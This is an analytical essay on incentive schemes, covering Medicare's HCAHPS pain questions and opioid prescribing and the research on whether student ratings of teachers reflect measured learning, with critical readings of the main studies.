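Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in *Moneyball in Medicare: Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found that even small incentives were followed by improvements in survival and spending at about 2,700 hospitals between 2015 and 2018. They did not test survey scores.

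Liu, Gauri and Jindal (2020), in *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals' Medicare Reimbursements*, found that pain management was the only survey measure that improved in response to the payments, and warned that removing it might weaken the programme. Papanicolas and colleagues, however, found no effect on pain. The improvement Liu's team found could be a fluke, since eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 34% chance of producing at least one false effect. But Norton's team also found the largest response for pain.

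In Heartland Daily News, Bateman reported the study alongside a survey in which most clinicians believed that hospitals had contributed to the opioid epidemic. But even if pain scores did rise, that does not show that doctors prescribed more opioids. Nurses may have answered calls for pain relief faster, or doctors may have used other drugs more.

### The dispute over the questions

The original survey had three questions about pain. In answer to the first, about 73% of patients said they had needed medicine for pain. These patients then reported how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often the staff did everything they could to help with it. Only "Always" counted towards the hospital's score. A patient whose doctor had sensibly refused a stronger drug might well answer "Usually" to both.

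Doctors complained that the questions punished them for prescribing cautiously. Steve Diaz, an emergency doctor in Maine, said in KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* that patients in pain think only about whether they will get a pill. In the spring of 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had just advised doctors to prescribe opioids in smaller doses and only when patients needed them. Doctors felt that one federal agency was telling them to prescribe less while another was paying their hospitals to keep patients free of pain.

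Tefera and Lehrman had answered such complaints in January 2016. They pointed out that the questions did not mention opioids or favour drugs over other treatments, and that little money was involved. They also said that CMS had designed the survey to compare whole hospitals and strongly opposed using it to judge individual doctors. But hospitals could still judge doctors by matching the answers to their own records, and the two officials admitted that CMS could not prevent this.

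They concluded that the programme gave hospitals no incentive to prescribe opioids. That conclusion is too strong. If opioids raised scores on the pain questions, hospitals would have had a small incentive to prescribe them, even though the questions never mentioned opioids.

Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, a campaign group, petitioned against the pain questions in April 2016, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade association, wanted a narrower change. Its *AHA urges CMS suspend pain-related questions hospital VBP program* (2016) reports that it asked CMS to suspend the use of the answers in setting payments, but to keep asking about pain and publishing the scores. It wanted redesigned questions to return to the payment formula later.

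In July 2016, CMS proposed to stop counting pain scores towards hospital payments from fiscal 2018 but to keep collecting and publishing them, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change, other actions combat opioid epidemic* (2016). The agency adopted the change in November. It said it wanted to remove any financial pressure that clinicians "may feel" to overprescribe, although Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* quotes its statement that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect".

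CMS continued to publish the pain scores, which left one complaint unanswered. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions From HCAHPS Survey* (2016) says the society had been worried about public reporting of the scores, which could put pressure on hospitals even if payment didn't depend on them.

CMS then rewrote the questions. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure for the HCAHPS* (2017) describes a trial of the new questions at 51 hospitals. They asked patients how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A doctor who explained why an opioid was a bad idea could still get "Always" on both. The new questions also distinguished between hospitals more reliably. With 300 completed surveys, the pair had a reliability of 0.87 after adjustment for differences between patients, compared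 with 0.71 for the old question about pain control and 0.83 for the one about staff doing everything they could.

CMS added the new questions to the survey in January 2018 but, despite these results, dropped them for patients discharged from October 2019 onwards. The questions never counted towards payments.

### Whether opioids raise the scores

Lee, Hu and Brummett (2017) ran the best-known test of the doctors' complaint in *Postoperative opioid prescribing and the pain scores*. They measured the opioids that more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals got from pharmacies in the 30 days after going home, then compared each hospital's average with its HCAHPS pain score.

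AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* reports that the nine hospitals that prescribed the least averaged under 356 milligrams of morphine equivalent per patient, and the nine that prescribed the most averaged over 465. Those limits equal roughly 47 and 62 oxycodone tablets of 5 milligrams each. The average pain scores were 69.5 in the lowest-prescribing group and 69.1 in the highest.

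Hospitals that sent patients home with more opioids did not get better scores. But the survey's pain questions covered the hospital stay, while the study measured drugs that patients took afterwards. Opioids given on the ward could have raised the scores without appearing in the data. With 47 hospitals, a correlation would also have to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest link. The study is too limited to support HealthExec's headline that prescribing more opioids won't affect scores.

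Patients' own ratings also suggest that going home with opioids makes little difference to satisfaction. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge from surgery* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries, 1,311 of whom went home with opioids. The median rating for pain treatment was 90 out of 100 in both groups. After adjustment, patients with opioids rated their satisfaction 0.9 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 3.4), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

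The patients given opioids also spent more of the following week in severe pain, a median of 20% of the time compared with 10%. Doctors had probably given opioids to the patients likely to have the most pain. The drugs may therefore have satisfied some patients who would otherwise have been unhappy, and statistical adjustment can't fully rule this out. Evidence from a policy change is less open to this objection. When a Michigan insurer limited opioid prescriptions, fewer surgical patients obtained the drugs and average satisfaction did not change, according to *Changes in Surgical Opioid Prescribing and Patient-Reported Outcomes After Implementation of an Insurer Opioid Prescribing Limit*.

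Some of the strongest complaints came from emergency departments. HCAHPS covers only patients who stay overnight, so an emergency patient who is refused oxycodone and sent home can't lower the hospital's score. Many emergency departments use commercial surveys instead. Schwartz and colleagues (2014) compared one such survey's results with the treatment records of more than 4,700 emergency patients and found no association between satisfaction and whether patients had received painkillers, including opioids.

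At Marion General Hospital in Indiana, however, the satisfaction ranking fell from the 58th percentile to the 14th soon after the emergency room halved its rate of opioid prescriptions over 18 months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Pain management in ER may significantly impact patient satisfaction*. There was no comparison hospital, and other changes in the emergency room during that time could have contributed to the fall. As with the English general practices, a small drop in the score could also have caused a large fall in rank.

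These results can all be true if refusing a request annoys the patient but the amount of opioid prescribed hardly affects satisfaction. If a refusal lowered a hospital patient's score by 11 points, as it did in the family-medicine study, and doctors refused one patient in 20, the average would fall by only about half a point. Each refusal would be unpleasant for the doctor, but researchers comparing 47 hospitals would probably not notice the effect.

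Pain relief matters to hospital ratings. Newswise's *Postsurgical Pain Control Linked to Patient Satisfaction With Hospital Experience* describes a study of 2,933 surgical patients at one trauma centre, in which those who were happier with their pain control were also happier with their whole stay. In CMS's trial, the two old pain questions predicted a hospital's overall rating better than any of the new ones. The overall rating still counts towards payments, so a hospital that thinks opioids please patients still has a financial reason to prescribe them. Removing the pain questions made this reason weaker and less obvious.

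### Acting on a mistaken belief

Doctors may have prescribed more opioids to try to raise the scores, even if this did not work. Calcaterra, Drabkin and colleagues (2017), in *A Qualitative Study of Hospitalists' Perceptions of Patient Satisfaction Metrics on Pain Management*, interviewed 25 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients). The hospitalists felt pressure from their institutions to earn high pain scores and thought it influenced opioid prescribing. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, one hospitalist said that a hospital "does not get paid" if it fails an audit of whether patients' pain was well controlled. This doctor greatly overestimated the incentive, since only about one-eighteenth of 1% of base payments depended on the pain score.

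Such a mistake can lower both the quality of care and the rating. In the worked example, a doctor divided her effort between quality and pleasing patients, and her rating was 0.3q + p, where q is quality effort and p is pleasing effort. Suppose pleasing effort has no effect, so that her true rating is only 0.3q, but she still believes the old formula. At a payment of 2 per rating point, she makes the same choices as before. Her quality effort falls from 1.00 to 0.80, which lowers her rating from 0.30 to 0.24.

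A researcher who studied doctors like her would correctly report that trying to please patients does not raise ratings, but would be wrong to conclude that the payments did no harm. The Michigan study is evidence against the belief that opioids raise scores, but for the same reason it can't show whether that belief changed what doctors prescribed.

A doctor would find it hard to discover the mistake. Patients react immediately when she refuses a request. Marion General's emergency director said patients had hit out at him, spat at him and yelled at him. The survey results come much later, and few of them concern any one doctor. Suppose 70% of a doctor's patients would say that their pain was always well controlled, and 20 of them return the survey. She has an 11% chance of scoring 55% or less by chance. If she had recently cut back on opioids, she would probably blame the low score on that.

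Pressure inside a hospital can also be greater than pressure from Medicare. An administrator who wants a higher ranking may circulate each doctor's scores or tie bonuses to them, as Kaiser Permanente did in Southern California. CMS discouraged hospitals from judging doctors by HCAHPS, but that advice is unlikely to matter to a doctor who sees her name near the bottom of a list.

Seen this way, CMS's decision to remove the pain questions was more reasonable than its statement made it sound. CMS was trying to reduce the pressure doctors felt to prescribe opioids, and removing the questions could do that whether or not the feeling was justified. But it also weakened the incentive to relieve pain, which about 70% of the patients in CMS's trial had experienced during their stay.

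### The missing study

The pain questions cannot have been the main cause of the opioid epidemic, because American opioid prescribing had been growing since the early 1990s and CMS did not begin the survey until 2006. CMS first published the results in 2008. By the CDC's count, prescriptions peaked in 2012, the year the payments began, and then declined. The survey could still have slowed the decline or added to prescribing in some hospitals.

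Comparing prescribing before and after the pain questions were removed from the payment formula would be a better test, but no published study appears to have done this. NBER's *Hospital Payment Incentives and Opioid Prescribing* describes a project on the subject, funded by the National Institute on Drug Abuse, but lists no results. Limited data are one obstacle. Medicare tracks opioids under its outpatient drug plans but has no similar programme for drugs given in hospitals, according to the 2019 *Report to the Congress* by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

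The timing also makes it hard to tell whether dropping the pain questions affected prescribing. Fiscal 2018 payments depended on patients treated in 2016, so by the time CMS adopted the change that November, hospitals had already treated most of the patients whose answers about pain would no longer count. The CDC had advised doctors to prescribe less that spring, so prescribing would probably have fallen anyway. Researchers could account for this by comparing hospitals in the programme with those outside it, as Papanicolas and colleagues did for survey scores. If the payments had encouraged opioid prescribing, it should have risen more at hospitals in the programme than at the others after 2012, and fallen more after 2016.

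## Meta-analyses of student ratings and measured learning

A university can't easily check whether students learn more from its best-rated lecturers, because lecturers teach different subjects and set their own exams. A multisection study avoids this problem by using a large course split into sections, each with its own teacher. All the students follow the same outline and take the same final exam, and they rate their teacher before taking it. The researcher then correlates the sections' average ratings with their average exam results.

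The sample size in such a study is the number of sections, so a course with 1,000 students in ten sections supplies only ten data points. Ideally, students would be assigned to sections at random, but universities can rarely do this. If stronger students choose the popular teachers, those teachers' sections will do better on the exam even if the teaching is no better. Some researchers therefore adjust the exam results for students' earlier grades or test scores. Despite this weakness, supporters and critics of student ratings long agreed that multisection studies were the best test of whether ratings reflect learning.

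### Cohen's estimate

Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined the results of 41 studies of 68 courses in a meta-analysis. The average correlation with student achievement was 0.43 for ratings of the instructor and 0.47 for ratings of the course. Cohen concluded that ratings were a valid measure of teaching. Reviewers repeated this conclusion for three decades, and a handbook for teachers stated as fact that students of highly rated teachers get better exam results.

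A correlation of 0.43 means that ratings account for 18% of the variation in exam results between sections. If ratings and results both follow bell curves, the better-rated of two teachers picked at random would have the better exam results 64% of the time. So even if Cohen's estimate were right, a university that used ratings to choose between two teachers would often choose the one with the worse exam results.

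Cohen's estimate was probably too high. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) point out that Cohen weighted every study equally, although some had only five sections and more than a third had ten or fewer.

### Why small studies exaggerate the link

Researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. With five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass this test. The threshold falls to 0.63 with ten sections, 0.36 with 30, and 0.20 with 100.

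If the true correlation were 0.10 and journals published only significant positive results, every published study with ten sections would report a correlation above 0.63, more than six times the true value. Published studies with 100 sections would also overstate the correlation, but they could report values as low as 0.20. Real journals were less strict, and most of the correlations in Cohen's data were not significant. But even a mild preference for significant results would make small published studies overstate the correlation on average.

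Correlations between ratings and learning also vary widely among small studies. In 1953, one researcher reported correlations of 0.89 and −0.80 for two introductory psychology courses with five sections each. A later study with eight sections found −0.94. The largest study, with 190 sections, found 0.04. Uttl and colleagues call correlations above 0.90 "impossibly high", but in a study of five sections they may be due to chance.

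### The reanalyses

Clayson (2009), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching: Are They Related to What Students Learn?*, found a much weaker link between ratings and learning than Cohen had. The simple average of the correlations was 0.33, but weighting the studies by their number of sections reduced it to 0.13. Clayson concluded that the link was small, did not hold for all teachers or subjects, and was weaker when researchers measured learning more objectively.

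Clayson calculated the weighted average of 0.13 by mistakenly treating the roughly 35 studies that remained from Cohen's meta-analysis as one study with 35 sections. Uttl and colleagues call the weighted average meaningless for this reason. If those studies averaged 20 sections each, counting every section would raise it to about 0.23.

Uttl's team reanalysed the data behind three earlier meta-analyses, going back to the original studies. The third was a 1989 paper in which Kenneth Feldman used Cohen's studies to examine ratings of particular aspects of teaching. Feldman's strongest result was a correlation of 0.57 between learning and ratings of the teacher's preparation and organisation. The team also assembled a new set of 97 multisection studies, 34 of which had adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability.

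The table shows three of their estimates for each set of data. The first is an average that gives larger studies more weight. The second is based only on studies with at least 30 sections. The third is the predicted result of an extremely large study, based on a line fitted to the studies' sizes and results.

| Data | Weighted average | Studies with 30 or more sections | Adjusted for small-study effects (95% confidence interval) |
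|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, instructor ratings | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Feldman, preparation and organisation | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.31) |
| Clayson | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.17) |
| New set, all 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| New set, 34 studies adjusted for ability | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from better-rated professors, but their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Cohen's main result fell to 0.27, still well above zero, and the estimate from all 97 studies is also positive. At a correlation of 0.12, the better-rated of two teachers would have the better exam results 54% of the time.

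The case for no link at all depends on the 34 studies that adjusted for ability. These studies are better because the adjustment accounts for strong students choosing popular teachers. But 394 of the roughly 1,040 sections in these studies come from three economics courses studied by one team, so the estimate could change if other universities ran studies as large. The confidence interval still rules out anything close to Cohen's 0.43.

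The adjustment for small studies also assumes that their higher correlations come from bias. They could instead reflect real differences, for example if the small studies used better questionnaires or covered subjects where students can judge teaching more easily.

### Researchers with an interest in the result

Some of the researchers who reported strong correlations sold rating questionnaires or worked for organizations that did. John Centra worked for the Educational Testing Service, which sold a questionnaire he developed. Peter Frey and Herbert Marsh each developed a questionnaire and founded a company to sell it. Papers rarely disclosed such ties, so Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, searched authors' CVs and other publications for them.

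Across the same 97 studies, the average correlation was 0.58 in the 15 with an author tied to a ratings company and 0.18 in the other 82. It was 0.06 in the 43 studies where the researchers did not find any conflict of interest. They counted deans and department heads as having a conflict because administrators need a cheap way to evaluate staff.

Small size alone doesn't explain the high correlations in the studies with company ties, although most of those studies were small. In a rough check using the paper's list of studies, 40 had ten sections or fewer. The ten of these with company ties have an unweighted average correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for the other 30. Excluding the company studies also brings the average for small studies closer to the 0.15 average for studies with more than ten sections.

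This does not prove that the companies' researchers distorted their results. They may have left disappointing studies unpublished, but professionally designed questionnaires may also measure teaching better than a form a department wrote for itself. All 15 studies came from the teams of Centra, Frey and Marsh, so the comparison depends on very few researchers.

The average correlation between student ratings and measured learning was 0.31 in studies published before 1981 and 0.06 in later ones. This decline is weak evidence that rewards made ratings less accurate. Goodhart's law would predict it if universities attached more consequences to ratings over time, but the later studies were also larger, came mostly from different academic departments and had no company ties.

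### The case for keeping ratings

Defenders of ratings can point out that exams measure a teacher's contribution imperfectly. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the sections' exam averages have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.12 implies a true correlation of about 0.19, which is 0.12 / √(0.8 × 0.5).

The teachers in a multisection study may also be similar, because they all teach the same course at the same university, and a narrow range of teachers weakens a correlation. If ratings varied twice as much among teachers in general as among those in the studies, the true correlation of 0.19 would rise to about 0.36.

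These corrections are reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether students can recognise good teaching. They are less helpful to a tenure committee, which has to compare teachers using the actual survey. They also leave a correlation of zero unchanged, whatever the reliability.

*Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (2016) interprets the older meta-analyses as showing that better teachers get slightly higher ratings. It gives Clayson's estimate a standard error of 0.19, which would make the estimate compatible with true correlations from about −0.24 to 0.50. On those figures, Clayson's result is consistent with Cohen's.

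A more modest defence is that ratings can be useful as one source of evidence among several. Illinois State University tells its staff that ratings do not directly measure learning and recommends using other evidence too. But the other evidence may be no better. Inglis (2019) describes an evaluation of "e-proofs", a way of teaching mathematical proofs, in which student feedback and expert peer review agreed, but a direct test of what students had learned showed that both were misleading.

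Multisection studies also make ratings look more valid than they are in one respect, because they compare teachers of the same course. Tenure committees often compare teachers of different courses, and students like some subjects more than others. In a survey that Uttl and colleagues cite, fewer than ten of 340 students were very interested in taking any of the statistics courses on offer, while nearly half were very interested in abnormal psychology. A good statistics teacher could therefore easily get lower ratings than a mediocre teacher of abnormal psychology.

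Recent work has not restored support for Cohen's estimate. *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning* (2025), a preprint, reports a correlation of 0.04 between ratings and later performance across 89 studies. The preprint deserves little weight because its theory section contains what looks like a leftover drafting instruction, to derive conditions "showing a 23% effort reallocation", and no derivation follows.

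Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, offer better evidence, from 160 courses at a veterinary school. Courses with higher ratings tended to have slightly lower scores on the matching part of an external exam (a correlation of −0.18). The study compared different courses rather than sections of the same course, so differences between subjects could explain the result. For example, students might dislike a subject that has an easy external exam.

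### Lenient grading

At the veterinary school, courses that gave higher grades also got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.35. Students may have been rewarding generous grading, but good teaching could also raise both grades and ratings. Students did not do better on the external exam in the subjects whose courses they had rated highly, which is some evidence against the good-teaching explanation.

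Cohen's meta-analysis found that ratings correlated more strongly with achievement when students already knew their final grades. Some of the link between ratings and learning may therefore have come from students giving higher ratings in return for good grades.

A change in grading policy at Wellesley College, a women's college, gives a clearer test. In autumn 2004 the college capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students at 3.33, or B+. Most humanities and social science departments had to lower their grades, while the sciences and economics were already below the cap. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared how grades and ratings changed in the two groups of departments.

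Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others, mainly because professors gave fewer As. Professors' ratings in those departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, from an average of 3.41. The share of students who "strongly recommended" the professor fell by five percentage points, and the share who did not recommend them rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Nearly all students responded, because the college let them see their grades promptly only if they submitted a rating.

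If lower grades caused the whole fall in ratings, each grade point raised ratings by about 0.65 points. A professor who raised average grades from B+ to A− would gain about 0.2 rating points. Generous grades would work like the effort spent on pleasing in the earlier worked example, except that they take the professor no time.

Students knew about the policy and may have been reacting partly to it rather than to their own grades. Enrolment in the affected courses also fell by nearly a fifth, so the mix of students giving ratings changed. But there is no obvious reason why teaching would have worsened in only those departments at that time, so the study is good evidence that stricter grading lowers ratings.

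Butcher and colleagues show what professors would risk by grading more strictly than their peers. Ratings fell in the affected departments, which also lost about 30% of their majors. The researchers argue that individual professors and departments are unlikely to accept such losses voluntarily, so the institution has to act. The study did not measure learning, and it does not show how many professors had been inflating grades to get better ratings.

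## Random assignment of students to highly and poorly rated teachers

Besides the problem of strong students choosing popular teachers, multisection studies are limited because they measure learning by an exam at the end of the same course. A teacher can prepare students for that exam without teaching them much that lasts, and reanalyzing the data can't correct for this.

A few universities avoid both problems because they assign students to teachers at random and require everyone to take later courses that build on the first. If a teacher's former students do better in those courses, with new teachers and new classmates, that teacher probably taught them more. The later courses need to be compulsory. Otherwise, weak students with a bad calculus teacher might give up mathematics, and those who carried on would make the teacher look good.

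### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

The best-known study of this kind, *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010), used the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy's registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across the sections of a course and otherwise assigns students at random. Carrell and West checked this by comparing each section with 10,000 simulated sections drawn from the same course. Of their 160 tests for unusual groupings by ability, four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance.

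Their main results concern introductory calculus, where professors had little control over their students' marks. The professors all taught the same syllabus, gave the same exam and could not add quizzes or assignments of their own. They divided the marking by question, so one professor marked question 1 for all students and another marked question 2. Nine later courses in mathematics, physics and engineering required calculus, and all students, including humanities majors, had to take the core curriculum.

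Carrell and West estimated two effects for each calculus professor, after allowing for students' earlier test scores and other characteristics:

- the effect on results in calculus itself
- the effect on the same students' results in the follow-on courses

The model also accounts for chance differences between sections, since one section may happen to have unusually strong students who would do well with any professor. Professors teach several sections, so a professor whose students do well in all of them is probably responsible for some of their success.

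Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at teaching calculus raised students' calculus results by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Professors' effects on students' results in follow-on courses varied by about as much.

Carrell and West estimated how much of a professor's effect on calculus results carried over to later results. The estimate was −0.14, meaning that students lost 0.14 points later for every point they gained in calculus, but it was not statistically significant. The uncertainty was so large that, taking the other estimates at face value, professors' effects on calculus results and on later results could have been perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively.

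### The two versions of the ratings result

In the working paper version of *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2008) studied more subjects and concluded that ratings were "poor predictors" of results in follow-on courses. They compared each student's grades with the ratings the student's professor received from other sections that term, so the student's own grade could not influence the rating.

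The 2008 version has 27 estimates of the link between ratings and follow-on results, covering nine survey questions in each of calculus, science and the humanities. Thirteen are negative, 14 are positive, and none is significant at the 5% level. For calculus, seven of the nine are positive. Students whose calculus professor was rated one point higher for how much students said they had learned did 0.077 standard deviations better in calculus and 0.014 standard deviations better in follow-on courses. The second difference is indistinguishable from zero.

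Carrell and West made a stronger claim in a March 2010 draft than in the article they published that year in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They wrote in the draft's abstract that professors who excel at raising results in their own course teach in ways that improve their ratings but "harm the follow-on achievement of their students". The draft covers only calculus. Higher ratings on all six questions shown went with better calculus results and worse follow-on results. The link to worse follow-on results was significant at the 5% level for three questions and only at the 10% level for the other three. The professor who ranked last for follow-on results had the sixth-best ratings.

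The two versions differ mainly in that the 2008 one compares the ratings with students' actual grades in follow-on courses, while the 2010 one compares them with the model's estimate of each professor's effect on those grades. Using this estimate may have created much of the negative link.

In the model, a section's luck affects calculus and follow-on results almost identically. If a professor's students do well in calculus but only average afterwards, the model's estimates therefore imply that the students were a strong group and that the professor lowered their later results. This creates a negative correlation between professors' estimated effects on calculus and on follow-on courses. A rough calculation from the paper's figures, assuming 2.6 sections per professor and six follow-on grades per student, gives a correlation of about −0.5 even if the true effects are unrelated. Adding the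 weak negative link that Carrell and West estimated gives −0.68, the correlation they report.

Suppose that ratings depend only on how well students do in calculus. Ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with estimated effects on calculus results, so their correlation with estimated effects on follow-on results would be around 0.36 × −0.68 = −0.24. Carrell and West found −0.31. Most of the apparent harm could therefore come from the method, and the tables support the 2008 wording better than the 2010 wording.

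Even if the estimate is taken at face value, the harm is small. Professors rated one point higher for helping students learn had an estimated effect on students' follow-on course results that was lower by 0.45 standard deviations of professors' effects. One standard deviation of those effects is only about 0.05 standard deviations of students' results, so the students' results would be at most about 0.02 standard deviations worse.

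Comparing junior and senior professors gives better evidence of a conflict between short-run and lasting learning. In the 2008 version, which again uses actual grades, students of full professors did 0.14 standard deviations worse in calculus than students of lecturers, who were mostly young officers with master's degrees. The professors' students then did 0.10 standard deviations better in follow-on courses. Both differences were significant. There was no such pattern in the humanities.

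### Random assignment at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a negative link between ratings and lasting learning at Bocconi University in Milan, a more ordinary setting than a military academy. Their 2011 working version covers 1,206 students who started in 1998 and took compulsory courses in management, economics, mathematics and law. The university randomly assigned them to a new class for each course. Within each degree programme, all classes in a course had the same syllabus and exam.

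Braga and colleagues judged teachers by how their students did in other compulsory courses, taken at the same time or later. A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective by this measure raised students' grades by 0.086 standard deviations. The gap between the best and worst teacher of a course averaged 0.23 standard deviations, which they estimated was worth about €14 a month in starting pay.

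More effective teachers got lower ratings for overall teaching quality, clarity and making the subject interesting. Teachers whose students got high grades in the teacher's own course got higher ratings. Students rated their teachers before the exam, so they were not reacting to their actual marks. But teachers usually marked their own classes' papers, so some of those high grades may reflect lenient marking that students expected.

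Braga and colleagues say that a one-standard-deviation increase in teacher effectiveness lowers the overall rating by about half a standard deviation. That looks too large, because in the same analysis effectiveness accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in ratings, a correlation of about −0.14. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

This result doesn't depend on the kind of model that causes problems in the 2010 Air Force paper. It also changed little when Braga and colleagues left out the courses in which students were most likely to have switched classes. But it comes from a single year's intake and 230 classes, and is weak enough that a similar study elsewhere could easily miss it.

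### Rating a course by how pleasant it was

Braga and colleagues explain their result with a model in which students rate a course by how much they got out of it, minus the effort it took. Teachers divide their time between real teaching, which pays off only if students work, and drilling for the exam, which gives everyone the same grade with no effort:

grade = m × h(effort) + (1 − m) × d

satisfaction = grade − effort² / (2 × ability)

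Here m is the share of real teaching, h(effort) is the grade a student earns by working under real teaching, and d is the grade that drilling produces. Students choose the level of effort that makes them most satisfied. Able students find effort less burdensome, so they work harder.

For example, suppose d is 2 and h(effort) is twice the square root of effort. The table compares a teacher who only drills with one who only does real teaching.

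| Student's ability | Teacher | Effort | Grade | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drills | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Real teaching | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Drills | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Real teaching | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The weaker student gets the same grade with either teacher but has to work for it under real teaching, so she rates the better teacher lower. The stronger student gets a much higher grade under real teaching and rates the better teacher higher. The average rating therefore depends on the mix of students in the class. In this example, the better teacher gets the higher average only if more than a third of the class are like the stronger student.

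The model predicts that grades vary more under good teachers, as they do in the table, and Braga and colleagues found this pattern. They also tested whether ratings reflect students' enjoyment by comparing ratings with the weather when students filled in the forms. On rainy days, the overall rating was about 0.9 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly one standard deviation. Ratings were also lower on cold days. Students completed the forms before that day's lecture, so the ratings shouldn't reflect gloomier teaching in the rain that day.

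The weather result suggests that mood affects ratings, but not that students punish teachers for making them work. Fog raised the overall rating by about 0.7 points, which is odd because few people find that fog improves their mood. Students filled in the forms near the end of each term, so the weather results may depend on a few unusual days.

The test of able students bears more directly on the model's main claim. Among the 56 classes with the largest share of students who had done well on the entrance test, the negative link between effectiveness and overall ratings was less than a third as strong as in the full sample. But the link was no weaker than average in the half of classes with the most such students, so it did not weaken steadily as the share of able students rose. The paper also reports a standard error of 0.000 for the 56-class estimate, which can't be right for so small a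 group. These results give only weak support to the plausible idea that able students reward good teaching.

### Evidence from other universities

Studies at three other American universities suggest that the negative link is not general.

| Study | Random assignment | Later outcome | Link with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West, 2008 version | Yes | Follow-on grades | None detected |
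| Carrell and West, 2010 version | Yes | Estimated effect on follow-on grades | Negative |
| Braga and colleagues | Yes | Grades in other compulsory courses | Weakly negative |
| Insler and colleagues | Yes | Follow-on grades | Negative, but positive among equally difficult instructors |
| De Vlieger and colleagues | No, but students had little choice | Grades in the next mathematics course | Little or none |
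| Warnick and colleagues | No | Next term's grades; earnings | Slightly positive; none |

The US Naval Academy also assigns new students to instructors at random. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 years of its records with ratings from RateMyProfessors, a public website where students score instructors' difficulty and overall quality. Only 321 of the 686 instructors had a profile, with an average of 13 reviews each, and the reviews were voluntary.

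Students of instructors with higher overall ratings did worse in the follow-on course. But students tended to rate easy instructors higher overall (the correlation between overall rating and difficulty was −0.6). When Insler and colleagues compared instructors of similar difficulty, students of the higher-rated ones did better later. Difficulty mattered about four times as much as the overall rating. So students may recognise some aspects of good teaching, but a single overall score mixes these with how easy the instructor is.

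De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange (2019), in *Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education*, studied a required algebra course at the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit university with many part-time students and instructors. The sample included 339,844 students in 26,384 sections, according to Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality*, and was much larger than at the academies. Students were not randomly assigned, but De Vlieger and colleagues argue that students had almost no choice of instructor.

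*Measuring Up* (De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange, 2017) found that an instructor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by 0.30 standard deviations in the current course and 0.20 in the next one. Instructors who raised grades in the current course also tended to raise them in the next, the opposite of what Carrell and West concluded about calculus. Instructors' effects on later grades did not correlate significantly with their ratings.

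The newest study, *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025), developed a method for ranking instructors at universities where students choose their own courses. It compares students who took similar courses in the past but now have different instructors. At Purdue University, which for some years assigned students randomly among the courses they asked for, the method ranked instructors much as estimates based on random assignment did, with a correlation of 0.83.

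Warnick and colleagues then applied the method to public universities in Texas and collected ratings from one of them, Texas Tech. Students of higher-rated instructors got slightly better grades the next term but did not earn more after college. Ratings correlated almost twice as strongly with how generously an instructor graded as with the instructor's effect on next term's grades. The earnings result needs some caution because the study estimates that an instructor one standard deviation better than average raises earnings by 17%, which is hard to believe when a degree takes dozens of courses.

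### Surveys of school pupils

School pupils seem to be better judges of teaching than these university results suggest. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded from 2009, collected pupil surveys, test scores and videos of lessons for about 3,000 American schoolteachers. Teachers whom one class rated highly tended to produce larger test-score gains in their other classes. The project later assigned classes to teachers at random and found that a combination of surveys, lesson observations and earlier test-score gains predicted which teachers' pupils would learn more, though that test did not isolate the surveys' contribution.

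The questions may explain some of the success. The survey asked pupils whether they agreed with statements about the classroom, rather than asking for an overall verdict. For example, it asked whether the class stayed busy and didn't waste time, and whether pupils learned to correct their mistakes. A pupil who sees a teacher every day for a year can answer these questions fairly well. The pupils were also taking part in research, so their teachers had less reason to seek good ratings than if their jobs had depended on the results.

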